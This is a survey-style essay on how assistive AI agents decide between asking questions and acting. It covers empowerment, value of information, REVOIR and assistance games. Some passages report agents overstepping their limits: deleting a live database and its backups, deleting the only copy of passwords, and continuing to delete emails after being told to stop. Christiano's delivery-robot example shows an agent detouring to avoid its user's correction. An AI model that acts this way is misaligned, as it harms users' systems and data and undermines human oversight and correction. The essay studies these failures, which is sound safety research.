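Empowerment goes furthest in leaving the person's preferences open, because the agent increases what they can bring about without trying to infer what they want. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a person's empowerment as the logarithm of the number of distinguishable situations they could reach by their own actions. Someone who can reach eight rooms has three bits of empowerment, and someone who can reach only two has one. A robot that controls the doors should open those that lead somewhere new. Opening a door that is too small for the person, or that leads to a room they can already enter, doesn't increase their empowerment.

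Du and colleagues put a simulated person in the middle of a grid, with heavy blocks on all four sides. An assistant could move the blocks but didn't know where the person wanted to go. When the assistant inferred the goal from two candidates, one of them correct, it always succeeded, and the person took 2.6 steps on average. It succeeded 55% of the time when the true goal was missing from its list, and 50% of the time when it considered every square a possible goal. An assistant that instead increased the person's empowerment always succeeded, but the person needed 4.8 steps.

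The failures show how correction can break down. The assistant sometimes put a block on the square the person was trying to reach. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further evidence, so neither of them moved again. Du and colleagues note that switching to empowerment at that point would have freed the square.

Counting reachable situations becomes impractical in larger settings. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) instead measures how much the person's current action affects what happens later. The system predicts future situations twice, once from the current situation and the person's action, and once without the action. The agent earns reward when including the action makes the prediction much better, because this means the person's choices are making a difference. The measure uses the person's actual behaviour, so the agent earns no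 reward for opening up possibilities the person never tries to use.

For a long enough horizon, and if the person's possible goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen, this measure E sets a floor under the person's reward:

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

Here J is the reward the person obtains, averaged over all the goals they might have, e is about 2.718, and β is again the reliability of their choices. Because J is an average, high empowerment guarantees some success on a typical goal, but we can infer little from it about success on the goal this person has today.

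The experiments used Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players prepare dishes together. A program trained to imitate human players played the human's role.

| Kitchen | Empowerment | Inferring the reward | Earlier empowerment method (AvE) | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

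The new method scored 21 to 40% more than random actions. It also beat a method that infers rewards, but that comparison is less informative because the inference method did no better than random actions in two kitchens and far worse in the third. A stronger inference method might have done better, as inference did in Du and colleagues' grid when the list of goals was short and correct.

In the flight example, an agent guided by empowerment would tend to hold both seats and let the user choose. That protects the user from a wrong booking, but leaves them with the decision they wanted to hand over. Buying a non-refundable ticket closes off options even when it is what the user needs. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that decides to have a child, a decision an assistant shouldn't try to prevent even though it leaves them fewer choices of holiday.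 It also warns that a designer must decide whose empowerment to increase, and that the method could be reversed to reduce an opponent's empowerment.

### Mistakes that nobody repairs

Acting first is sensible only if agents hold back when a mistake would be hard to undo. Ji and colleagues tested whether they do, using 69 routine software operations jobs, such as deleting old files, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. They wrote each job in 32 ways, for a total of 2,208 requests, varying how clearly the request stated the action and identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents worked without asking for permission before each step.

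When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 55.8 to 67.8% of cases, depending on the agent and model. As a share of all runs, including those in which they took no action, the range was 27.0 to 46.3%. Vague targets were the biggest problem. When the target was fully named, 67.9% of the actions were correct and went no further than they should, compared with 8.6% when it was vague, such as "the old one" when several things fit.

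Agents acted almost as often when the possible damage was greater, on 64.0% of requests that affected a shared or live system and 65.5% of those that affected a contained one. Under the rule p × r < c, a large rise in r should have made them far more cautious. Agents could recognise the danger only from the wording of the request, so they may have missed it. The models also included small ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and stronger models might do better. But Ji and colleagues describe a real case from 2026, in which an agent working on a test system for PocketOS deleted the company's live database and its backups, disrupting the car-rental businesses that relied on it.

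Agents can also overstep when the request is harmless. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, asked four agents to tidy a folder containing two pieces of rubbish, two project files, and the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four deleted the passwords.

Telling the agent what it may touch can prevent some overstepping. Qu and colleagues ran 76 hand-picked scenarios with and without such a statement. Claude Code, running a model called GLM-4.6, overstepped in none of them with the statement and in 17.1% without it. Two other models showed similar increases when the statement was removed. But the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points across a broader set of scenarios that also varied in other ways, so the larger figure comes from cases where the statement matters most. *SNARE* (2026), a follow-up, used tasks designed to provoke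 overstepping and found it in 19.5% of runs.

Stopping an agent halfway isn't always possible either. In February 2026, TechCrunch reported that Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, had connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to suggest what to delete and wait for her approval. Instead, it began deleting messages on its own. She noticed at once and used her phone to tell it to stop, but it kept going until she ran to the computer it was running on. By her account, the agent had shortened its record of their conversation to save space and lost the instruction to wait.

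Unnoticed mistakes can cause more trouble later. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave coding agents chains of twenty requests taken from the histories of real projects. Agents that could complete most of the requests in isolation completed only about half of the chains. Once verified, agent-written code was nearly as good to build on as human code, so the problem was mistakes that the agents failed to catch and then built on. Asking the agents to review the work helped little, because they could barely distinguish correct work from incorrect. A user who waits for the finished product before correcting anything may therefore have to fix both the original mistake and everything that depends on it.

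Supporters of acting first can accept all this and let the agent act freely only on steps it can undo. Ji and colleagues recommend that the operating system enforce confirmation for irreversible actions, so that safety doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. Qu and colleagues' results suggest that an agent can check with the user and still get the work done. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and 1.1% inside OpenHands, a program that asks before continuing. Across the models they compared, agents completed 74.8% of their tasks in OpenHands and 69.9% in Claude Code. The OpenHands figures for overstepping leave out runs that timed out, and the two programs differ in other ways, so the questions may not explain the whole gap.

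## Asking only when the answer is worth its cost

The rule p × r < c covers a single question that settles everything. An agent usually has many possible questions, most of which would settle only part of what it needs to know, and each answer changes how useful the others would be. On a third view, the agent should weigh how much each answer might improve its decision against the burden of asking, repeat the calculation after every answer, and start the job once no question is worth asking.

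Howard's subtraction gives the value of each question, but someone has to supply the numbers. Dong and colleagues have a language model do it. At each turn, their agent:

1. takes a list of preferences the user might have and gives each one a probability, based on the conversation so far;
2. works out which action is best under that belief and what it is worth;
3. writes a few questions that have a fixed set of answers, such as yes and no;
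4. predicts what the user would answer under each possible preference, and so how likely each answer is;
5. adds each imagined answer to the conversation, states its probabilities again, and works out what the best action would then be worth;
6. averages those results for each question, then subtracts the worth of acting now and the price of asking.

The agent then uses the rule given earlier to decide whether to ask or act. After a real answer, it repeats the process, up to a set limit on questions.

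### The same rule at different stakes

Dong and colleagues tested this on four tasks, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the first, the agent guessed which of 100 animals the other player had in mind, and a correct guess was worth 1. In the second, it chose among 15 diseases, starting from records of real conversations between doctors and patients, and a correct diagnosis was worth 10. The third was the flight task described earlier, where the agent picks one of three new flights. The fourth was online shopping with details such as size and colour removed from the request.

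They compared the agent with four simpler ones. One never asked, one asked a fixed number of questions, one decided for itself when to stop, and one kept asking until its stated confidence passed a threshold. The threshold agent ignores the stakes, so it can stop too early or ask unnecessary questions, as two of their examples show. In one diagnosis, the model was 90% confident after nine questions that the patient had irritable bowel syndrome, which was wrong. A 90% threshold would have ended the questioning there. The model still estimated the value of another question at 0.70, well above the 0.05 needed to justify asking it, so the agent continued and changed its diagnosis to constipation. In an animal game, the agent stopped after eight questions with the right answer, an alpaca, although it was only 55% confident. The threshold would have required nine more questions to reach the same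 guess.

With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 per question, the agent scored 14.14 on animals and diseases combined, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. The figures work out as the total for ten animal games and one diagnosis, minus the penalty for questions. On flights, the agent raised the reward from 0.17 to 0.36 with an average of 1.5 questions, and an agent that always asked four did no better.

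Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they tuned only the alternatives. In their tables, however, another method is ahead in five places, twice by no more than 0.02. One is the comparison above, where asking up to 20 questions every time scored 14.40. The clearest failure came with the highest penalty for asking, 0.20, where the agent scored −0.96 and an agent that asked nothing scored 0. If the agent's estimates had been accurate, asking could not have scored worse on average than staying silent, so it must have overestimated the value of its questions or had bad luck.

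### An informative question that changes nothing

Many systems, including Pep and the robots that learn from comparisons, instead choose questions by information gain. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) applies this method to agents that use software tools. Information gain is convenient because the designer doesn't have to say what any outcome is worth, but it can favour the wrong question.

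Suppose an agent has to book a hotel for a user who is equally likely to be travelling for a conference, a wedding, a holiday or a job interval. The hotel by the station suits all four, but it doesn't accept dogs, and there is a 10% chance that the user is bringing one. The right hotel is worth 10 and the wrong one 2.

| Question | Information gain | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| Why are you travelling? | 2 bits | 0 |
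| Are you bringing a dog? | 0.47 bits | 0.8 |

Asking about the trip removes about four-fifths of the agent's uncertainty but doesn't change the booking. Asking about the dog removes much less, but has a one-in-ten chance of preventing a loss of 8. An agent that asks the most informative question first and stops once 80% of its uncertainty is gone would ask about the trip and book the hotel by the station without learning about the dog. An agent that weighs each question's expected benefit against a penalty of 0.5 per question would ask only about the dog, then book.

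The two measures agree more often when every detail matters about equally, as in a guessing game where the agent has to identify one animal. Information gain also makes sense when the agent will use what it learns for many later decisions that nobody can list yet. For example, knowing why the user is travelling might help it choose restaurants.

### Counting on the user to object

Dong and colleagues' agent treats its action as final, but users of real assistants can often point out a mistake afterwards. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called REVOIR that accounts for this possibility and works without a ready-made list of preferences.

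Its belief is a small set of weighted hypotheses written in ordinary language. Suppose a user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. A language model might propose that the user means the 1947 film, with Edmund Gwenn, or the 1994 remake, with Richard Attenborough. The model scores each hypothesis from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and the scores are converted to weights that add up to one. After each message from the user, the model can keep, revise or drop hypotheses. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues chose these scores over the probabilities that a language model assigns to text, because those probabilities change with irrelevant features such as typing errors and length.

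To value a question, REVOIR imagines the answer a user would give under each hypothesis, updates the weights, and estimates how good its next action would then be:

V(ask) = average of V(act) after the answer − cost of the question and its answer

To value acting, it starts with R, the expected reward of its current best action minus the cost to the user of reading it. If the user can correct the result, it adds what would happen next:

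V(act) = R now + k × (average of R after a correction − cost of the correction)

REVOIR estimates k, the chance that the user objects, as one minus the weight of the leading hypothesis. If the action is final, k is zero. REVOIR asks when V(ask) is higher than V(act) and otherwise acts.

Suppose the weights for the two films are 0.7 and 0.3, a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and asking a question and getthe answer subtracts 0.1. If the assistant gets only one try, naming Gwenn is worth 0.7 and asking is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so it should ask. If the user can correct a wrong answer, and the correction also subtracts 0.1, naming Gwenn is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97, so it should answer. Asking is better only if a correction subtracts more than 0.33. The reasoning is the same as for acting first, except that the agent repeats the comparison at every turn.

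The estimate of k is crude because it depends only on how unsure the agent is, not on what the agent is about to say. A reply that named both actors would satisfy either user, but REVOIR would still assume a 30% chance of a correction.

### Ambiguous questions, with and without corrections

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a collection of 2,000 ambiguous factual questions. GPT-4o mini, a language model, played the user and was given the correct meaning of each question. The same model scored the final answer from 0 to 1. Messages had no penalty up to a set length, beyond which the penalty rose steadily, reaching 1 at twice that length.

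They also built an information-gain version, which rewards certainty instead of a good answer and is otherwise unchanged. The table shows results for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. For both REVOIR and the information-gain version, the first 200 words of each agent message and the first 100 words of each user message carried no penalty.

| | Questions, answer final | Score | Questions, user can correct | Corrections | Score |
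|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 3.95 | 0.544 | 1.73 | 1.34 | 0.562 |
| Information gain | 5.32 | 0.540 | 5.66 | 1.25 | 0.577 |
| Asking until sure enough | 3.86 | 0.522 | 9.91 | 1.95 | 0.541 |
| Model decides for itself | 3.80 | 0.541 | 4.45 | 0.64 | 0.568 |

The scores are close together. Answering without any questions scored 0.495, and a model that had seen the correct answer scored only 0.619, which leaves little room for improvement. REVOIR's main advantage is that it made less work for the user. When corrections were possible, its combined number of questions and corrections fell from 3.95 to 3.07 per conversation, while the total rose for every other method. REVOIR's total also fell at five of the other six word limits. At the tightest limit, it rose from 1.94 to 2.24, although the answers improved.

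REVOIR uses more computing. In the version with final answers, it used between 10,600 and 21,500 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 2,600 for the model that decided for itself. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues leave this out of the calculation, reasoning that most of the burden falls on the user.

Letting a model think for longer did not have the same effect. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort and let it decide when to ask. Above the low setting, it asked very few clarifying questions, and its answers did not steadily improve. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved similarly. The researchers suggest that models use the extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to consider whether to ask. These are all small models, so larger ones may behave differently.

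Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also avoided the choice by covering several interpretations in one answer. When asked about Santa, it listed the actors from four versions of the story. With some reasoning allowed, its direct answers outscored every method that asked questions, partly because the scoring did not penalise length. This can work well for factual questions if the user doesn't mind a long reply, but an agent booking a flight has to choose one.

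### Breakfast in a simulated kitchen

The second test was closer to a real job. *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) has an agent prepare breakfast in a simulated house described entirely in text. There are eight tasks, such as making an omelette, and 16 simulated users with an average of 14 preferences each, of which five or six apply to any one task. One user might want non-dairy milk, for example, or drinks before food. The agent can search cupboards, handle objects and ask questions of the user, played by a language model. Short programs then check which preferences the breakfast satisfied, and an agent that leaves out the tea fails every preference about tea.

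Patel and colleagues wanted to train a model to ask better questions. Their method, Reflection-DPO, uses a "teacher" model that can see the user's preferences and a "student" that can't. The student attempts the task, and at each step the teacher shows what it would have done instead. If the teacher adds almonds to the cereal, the student has to write a question that might have led it to do the same, such as one about toppings. The method then measures how much the question helps:

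gain = P(teacher's action, given the question) − P(teacher's action, without it)

where P is the probability that the student would choose that action. If the gain is large enough, the student learns to ask the question at that point. Otherwise it learns to copy the teacher's action, provided that the action is not too unlikely for the student. Like the value of information, this measure rewards questions that change what the agent does, but it puts no price on them.

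| | Preferences satisfied, new users | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never asking | 28.6% | 0 |
| Untrained model | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| Reflection-DPO | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Asking before every action | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| Teacher, who knows the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

When Patel and colleagues trained the student to copy only the teacher's actions and not its questions, the student satisfied 16.5% of preferences, well below a model that never asks. It had learned to act as if it knew the user's preferences, but it had no way of finding them out. The agent that asked before every action wasted some questions on things it could have checked itself, such as whether the stove was on medium heat.

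Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran REVOIR on the same tasks as Reflection-DPO, with the same underlying model, Llama 3.1 70B. REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of preferences for users it had examples for and 56.0% for new users, compared with 44.1% and 42.9% for Reflection-DPO. It asked about two questions per task, a fifth as many as Reflection-DPO.

Some of that improvement came from information about other people. REVOIR's instructions included complete preference profiles of earlier users. For the 58.8% result, those profiles included the current user's own, so the 56.0% for new users is the fairer figure. Without any profiles, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, roughly as many as the agent that asked 22 questions, and it did so only when it kept a separate probability for each preference. When its hypotheses were complete profiles instead, still without earlier users' profiles as examples, it satisfied 33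 to 36%, no better than prompting a model to reason before it acts.

REVOIR also asked all its questions before it started work in the kitchen, while the other agents could ask as they worked. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues regard this as a handicap for REVOIR. The result is therefore more direct evidence for a short interview with well-chosen questions than for asking during the job. REVOIR stopped asking because it expected to gain almost nothing from further answers, not because of the penalty for each question, which was only 0.0005.

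### Taking turns to ask and act

Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, studied a cooperative version of Battleship for two players. The Captain has to sink ships hidden on a grid of 64 squares, and on each turn either fires at a square or asks the Spotter a question. The Spotter can see the ships but may answer only yes or no. In 126 games played by 42 people, some players alternated between questions and shots, while others asked many questions before firing at all. Pairs who asked more questions tended to aim better.

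Their automated Captain keeps a large sample of possible boards, each with a weight. After an answer, it multiplies the weight of each board that fits by 1 − ε and the weight of each board that doesn't by ε, where ε is the chance that the Spotter made a mistake. A single wrong answer therefore can't rule out the true board. The Captain picks its next question by information gain, but decides whether to ask it by looking at the next shot. It asks if

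γ × (expected chance of a hit after the answer) > chance of a hit now

and otherwise fires at the square most likely to contain a ship. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that acts as the price of waiting. If the best shot now has a 50% chance of a hit and an answer would raise that to 60% on average, a Captain with γ = 0.9 asks, because 0.54 is more than 0.50. With γ = 0.8 the figure is 0.48, so it fires.

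Adding these calculations raised Llama 4 Scout's win rate against people from 8% to 82%, and against GPT-5 from 0 to 67%. Even with the calculations, it cost about 1% as much to run as GPT-5. Part of the problem had been that 18.5% of the questions Llama 4 Scout asked on its own could not have given it any new information. The win rates reflect better questions, better aim and the rule for choosing between asking and shooting, so they don't show how much the rule contributed.

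Battleship is also an easier setting than most jobs. A program can generate boards that follow the rules and work out the answer to a question on each one, but no program can do this for everything a traveller might want. And all the Captain's questions are about where the ships are, so an informative question usually helps the Captain hit them.

### Two answers that matter only together

All three methods look only one step ahead, so they can miss questions that are useful in combination. Suppose a night train is worth 10 to the user if they sleep well on trains and have a free morning after arriving, and 0 otherwise. A flight is worth 6 either way. Each condition is true with probability 0.5, independently of the other, so the train is worth 2.5 on average before the agent asks anything. If the agent asks about one condition and the user says yes, the train is worth 5, still less than the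 flight. Neither question could change the booking by itself, so the agent values each at zero and books the flight.

An agent that knew both answers would book the train one time in four, which raises the expected worth from 6 to 7. Each question costs 0.3, and the agent would ask the second only if the first answer is yes, so asking would cost 0.45 on average. An agent that follows the one-step rule therefore misses a net gain of 0.55.

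Something similar may have happened in Dong and colleagues' animal game. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, their agent stopped after about 12 questions and guessed correctly 76% of the time, while the agent that always asked 20 guessed correctly 87% of the time. The extra eight questions raised the expected reward by 0.11 and added only 0.08 in penalties.

Looking further ahead quickly requires much more computation. According to *Depth or Description?* (2026), the number of calculations grows roughly as (number of questions × number of answers)^k for k steps. With five questions and two answers each, one step takes about 10 calculations and three steps take about 1,000. A method that needs less computation is to look at one question, then assume that the agent will follow the one-step rule until its questions run out. This would solve the train example, because once the user says yes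 to the first question, the second is worth 2 by itself.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues accept that their method is myopic and call for efficient ways to look further ahead. Grand and colleagues reply that planning over beliefs is intractable in general and that looking one step ahead works well in practice. It did in Battleship, but their Captain always fires wherever a hit is most likely, even if a slightly less likely square would reveal more about where the other ships are.

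### Who sets the price

Dong and colleagues call their method parameter-free because nobody has to tune a confidence threshold for each task, but somebody still has to decide how much a question costs and how much a correct diagnosis is worth. They assign every question the same cost and acknowledge that real mental effort is more complicated. They also point out that the rule accepts any cost function, so a better one can replace theirs. Setting a cost is more practical than setting a threshold because a user who values avoiding a question at 0.05 can use that cost for both animals and diseases, while the right confidence threshold depends on the stakes of each task.

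REVOIR lets the user set the word limits. It penalizes each message separately, so ten short questions incur no more penalty than one. To test other penalties, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount from the score for each question or correction. REVOIR did best whenever this amount was above 0.008 for final answers, or above 0.002 when users could correct them, and came second when clarifications carried no penalty. However, for each penalty they picked whichever word limit turned out best, and chose the other methods' settings the same way, so a user who guessed the wrong limit would get worse results.

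None of these measures of a question's burden accounts for other questions competing for the same person's attention. They also leave out privacy, which Dong and colleagues raise as a concern. An agent can get a valuable answer by asking about something the user would rather not discuss.

### Probabilities on request

The calculation also relies on probabilities that a language model gives when prompted, which may not match what the model acts on or what is true. Dong and colleagues checked how often the model's top guess was right at each level of stated confidence, and found a reasonable match for animals and a worse one for diseases. They argue that the method works despite this mismatch and will improve as models become better calibrated.

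Under Bayes' rule, an agent's beliefs after the possible answers must average out to its current belief, so if one answer would make it more confident in a guess, another must make it less confident. A model that states new probabilities after each imagined answer may break this rule, as well as being overconfident. Suppose it is 70% sure of the right flight, then says 80% after imagining a yes and 80% after imagining a no. The question can't help it choose, but with 8 points at stake the calculation gives it a value of 0.8 points. Errors of this kind would explain why Dong and colleagues' agent kept asking when the penalty for asking was too high. The Captain in Battleship largely avoids them because a program counts the boards.

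REVOIR also depends on predicting how the user will reply. To test what happens when that prediction is wrong, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had the simulated user dismiss a fifth of the questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still gave the best answers when they could not be corrected later. When corrections were possible, it came within 0.004 of the information-gain version on the smaller model while asking about half as many questions. The pattern held when the share of dismissive replies was raised to as much as 90%, but models that decided for themselves when to ask got noticeably worse.

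All the users in these conversations were simulated. Nine people later read some of the conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but accepted 10 of the 18 answers it had rejected. Real users may therefore correct an assistant less often than the simulated user did in REVOIR's tests, either because they are satisfied or because they don't bother to object.

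## Planning the learning and the work as one problem

The agents in the last section judge one question at a time, so they can miss two questions that are useful only together. A fourth view is that the agent should plan the whole job and treat what it will learn as one of the results of each action. Its plan can then include a question whose answer becomes useful three steps later, or a first attempt made partly to see how the person reacts.

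Safety is another reason to plan this way, because an agent that mixes learning and acting carelessly can end up avoiding the person it works for. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, explains how in a note on inverse reinforcement learning and the value of information, published on the explanatory website Arbital. He considers an agent that finds the reward function that best explains what the user has done so far, then takes the action with the highest reward under that function. This procedure causes no trouble if all the learning happens before the work starts, but an agent that asks questions or hears objections during a job has to learn while it works.

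### A robot that avoids its user

In Christiano's example, a robot is delivering an item from a shop. It assigns a 60% probability that the user wants the item at home and 40% that they want it at the office. Delivering to the right address is worth 1 and to the wrong one 0. One route home passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch. If the user sees the robot heading for the wrong place, they will say so, and the robot will change its destination. The robot ought to take the route past the restaurant, but if it can predict its own behaviour, it will take a detour to avoid it.

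It does this because it scores both routes using its current best guess, which is that only home delivery has any value. On the restaurant route there is a 40% chance that the user will send it to the office, so that route scores 0.6. The detour scores 1, minus a penalty for the extra distance. The robot will therefore accept a penalty of up to 0.4 to avoid the user. In reality, the restaurant route always ends at the right address and is worth 1 to the user, while the detour may be worth as little as 0.6.

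Averaging the two reward functions doesn't remove the problem. The averaged function gives home a reward of 0.6 and the office 0.4, so the detour scores 0.6 and the restaurant route scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The robot would still give up as much as 0.08 in reward to avoid a correction.

Simpler repairs fail too. A robot that ignores feedback will go to the house however much the user protests, and will still take the detour if the user might switch it off. A robot that doesn't foresee that it will change its mind has no reason to hide from the user, but it won't seek the user out either. Christiano points out that in other situations it could go round in circles and achieve nothing.

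He suggests two remedies. One is for the robot to learn preferences about its own conduct as well as about deliveries. Users would say they don't want the robot to dodge them, and it could learn this the same way it learns addresses. What it learns would then work more like a robust set of instructions than a description of what the user ultimately cares about.

Alternatively, the designer could give the robot a fixed goal, defined indirectly as doing what the user's preferences favour, judged on all the evidence the robot will ever have. New evidence would change its beliefs about the user but not its goal. If the user pointed towards the office, the robot would conclude that the office had been the right address all along, so it would have no reason to avoid finding out. The definition has to include future evidence, because a goal judged on past evidence alone would be the faulty procedure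 again.

Christiano finds the fixed goal more attractive in principle and easy to apply in simple cases, but harder to apply when the robot can't calculate the probabilities. Learned preferences about conduct are more makeshift, though they suit an agent with limited memory and approximate reasoning. Because both options are reasonable, he doesn't consider the problem a serious obstacle.

### One reward for two players

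Assistance games, in which a human and a robot share a reward that only the human knows at the start, build on the fixed goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game by these parts:

- S, the situations the world can be in, and T, the probability of each next situation given the current one and what both players do;
- A^H and A^R, the actions open to the human and to the robot;
- Θ, the set of preferences the human might have;
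- R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), the reward when the players take actions a^H and a^R in situation s and the human's preferences are θ;
- P₀, the probabilities of the starting situation and of θ;
- γ, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

Only the human learns θ at the start. At each step, both players see the situation, act, see what the other did and receive the reward. Both players' policies can depend on everything that has happened, but only the human's can also depend on θ. The best pair of policies earns the highest total reward, averaged over the starting probabilities. Since the reward is always the human's, a robot that sees that someone wants coffee in the morning learns to make them coffee, not to want coffee itself.

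Games in which each player holds private information are usually extremely hard to solve, and the running time can grow doubly exponentially. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simplify this one by imagining a coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "do this if you want to leave early, and that if you want to pay less". The human follows the rule, and the coordinator updates its belief about θ from the human's action.

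The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of step-by-step decisions in which some relevant information is hidden. The number of hidden states is only the number of situations times the number of possible preferences. At least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the current situation and the robot's belief about θ, so neither player needs to track the full history. The problem can still be very large, because the coordinator has to choose among rules. With three human actions and two possible preferences there are 9 rules, but with 20 preferences there are about 3.5 billion.

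If the robot already knows how the human behaves under each set of preferences, it only has to choose its own actions. The worth of situation s under belief b is then

V(b, s) = the highest value, over actions, of (expected reward now + γ × average of V(b′, s′))

where s′ is the next situation and b′ is the belief after seeing what happens. The formula contains no bonus for learning. A question has a negative reward now, because it takes up the user's time, and any benefit comes through the second term, when a better belief leads to better actions. If only one decision remains after the answer, the calculation is the same as for the value of information. The human has a similar reason to teach, since they also receive the reward from whatever the robot does later.

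### Five trips for one traveller

Suppose the user from the first flight example will make five trips, with the same preference and the same two flights on sale each time. The right flight is still worth 10 and the wrong one 2, and the agent still gives "early" a probability of 0.7. The user is hard to reach, so asking a question subtracts 6 from the total value.

| Plan | Expected worth of five trips |
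|---|---|
| Book the early flight every time and learn nothing | 5 × 7.6 = 38 |
| Ask before the first booking | 5 × 10 − 6 = 44 |
| Book the early flight and learn the preference from the user's reaction | 7.6 + 4 × 10 = 47.6 |

A myopic agent values an answer at only 2.4, its worth on the next trip, and never asks. If it learns nothing from the user's reactions, it ends up with 38. An agent that plans for all five trips values the answer at 12 and asks, unless it expects the first booking to reveal the preference anyway.

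If the reaction reveals the preference only half the time and is otherwise uninformative, the best plan is to book the early flight first, then ask before the second trip if still unsure. This is worth 7.6 + 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 34 = 44.6, slightly more than asking at the start. Asking at the start would be better if the reaction were informative less than 40% of the time, or if the first trip were to the wedding, where the wrong flight is worth −20. In the wedding case, booking first would be worth only 1 + 40 = 41, even if the reaction always revealed the preference.

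### Cooking before the answer arrives

An agent that learns a complete reward function before it starts work can't follow a plan like this. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, describes three things an agent can do if it can learn while it works, and illustrates them in simulated kitchens.

An agent that plans its learning and its work together can plan around feedback it has yet to receive. For example, a robot has to bake a pie for someone who is out, and it doesn't know which filling they want. It makes the dough, which every pie needs, and asks about the filling when the person returns. If the person will be back too late for that, it bakes the pie people usually like best.

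It can also wait to see whether a question becomes relevant. In another kitchen, the robot knows that the person wants apple pie, but some of the apples may have worms, and it doesn't know whether the person would want wormy apples in the compost. It asks only if it finds worms. An agent with a separate learning phase would have to decide whether to ask before it had checked the apples.

Finally, the robot can learn from work the person does themselves. For example, the person may want either a cake or a pie. Both need dough, so picking up the dough first would be efficient, but someone who wants cake picks up the chocolate first to signal their choice. The robot waits to see what they take, then adds the remaining ingredients, so neither has to ask or answer questions.

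An agent can get some of the benefit of the first two advantages without fully solving an assistance game, for example by searching for fares before asking its questions or by recalculating the value of a question after each step. But it has to be free to return to the user after it has started work. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) gives some evidence from simulations that involving the person throughout can improve results. Its assistant recommends decisions, lets the person make them, and learns from what they do. It did significantly better than methods that first learned the person's reward function and then took over all the decisions.

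### Teaching with paperclips

The chocolate in Shah and colleagues' kitchen is a small sacrifice made to communicate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example about office supplies to work out when such a sacrifice is worthwhile. A human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

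Suppose θ is 0.52, so the human slightly prefers paperclips. A human who acted as if alone would make two paperclips. If the robot expects people to act that way, it concludes that θ is above 0.5, uses the average, 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips. If the human makes one of each, the robot concludes that the two are equally valuable and makes 50 of both.

| Human makes | Worth | Robot makes | Worth | Total |
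|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | 1.04 | 90 paperclips | 46.8 | 47.84 |
| One of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

The human gives up 0.04 and gets 3.2 more from the robot. In general, making two paperclips leads to a total of 2θ + 90θ = 92θ and making one of each leads to 51, so one of each is better than two paperclips when θ is below 51/92, or about 0.55. By the same reasoning, one of each is better than two staples when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.45. The human should therefore make one of each when θ is between these two values. The robot's responses are still the best ones when the human does this, so neither player gains by changing policy.

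Teaching mainly helps people who are nearly indifferent, so averaged over every θ it adds only about 0.27 to a total of 69. It could matter more in other tasks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated demonstrations on a grid. In one example, the grid had two rewarding areas. A demonstrator acting alone went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anything else, while a demonstrator that was teaching visited both. Across 500 random reward functions, with either 3 or 10 features, robots learned more from teaching and then earned more reward.

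The result poses a difficulty for ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, because experienced users who understand how the robot learns from them have a reason to stop demonstrating the task efficiently.

### A bound on the cost of guessing

Many researchers set assistance games aside because they are hard to solve. The problem remains hard even if the person never teaches the assistant. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) models a person who has a goal, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, and who chooses each action with a fixed probability that depends on that goal. The assistant sees the actions but not the goal. Finding the assistant's best plan is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has a predictable effect. This means that the problem is as hard as any that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and nobody knows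 a fast general method for solving it.

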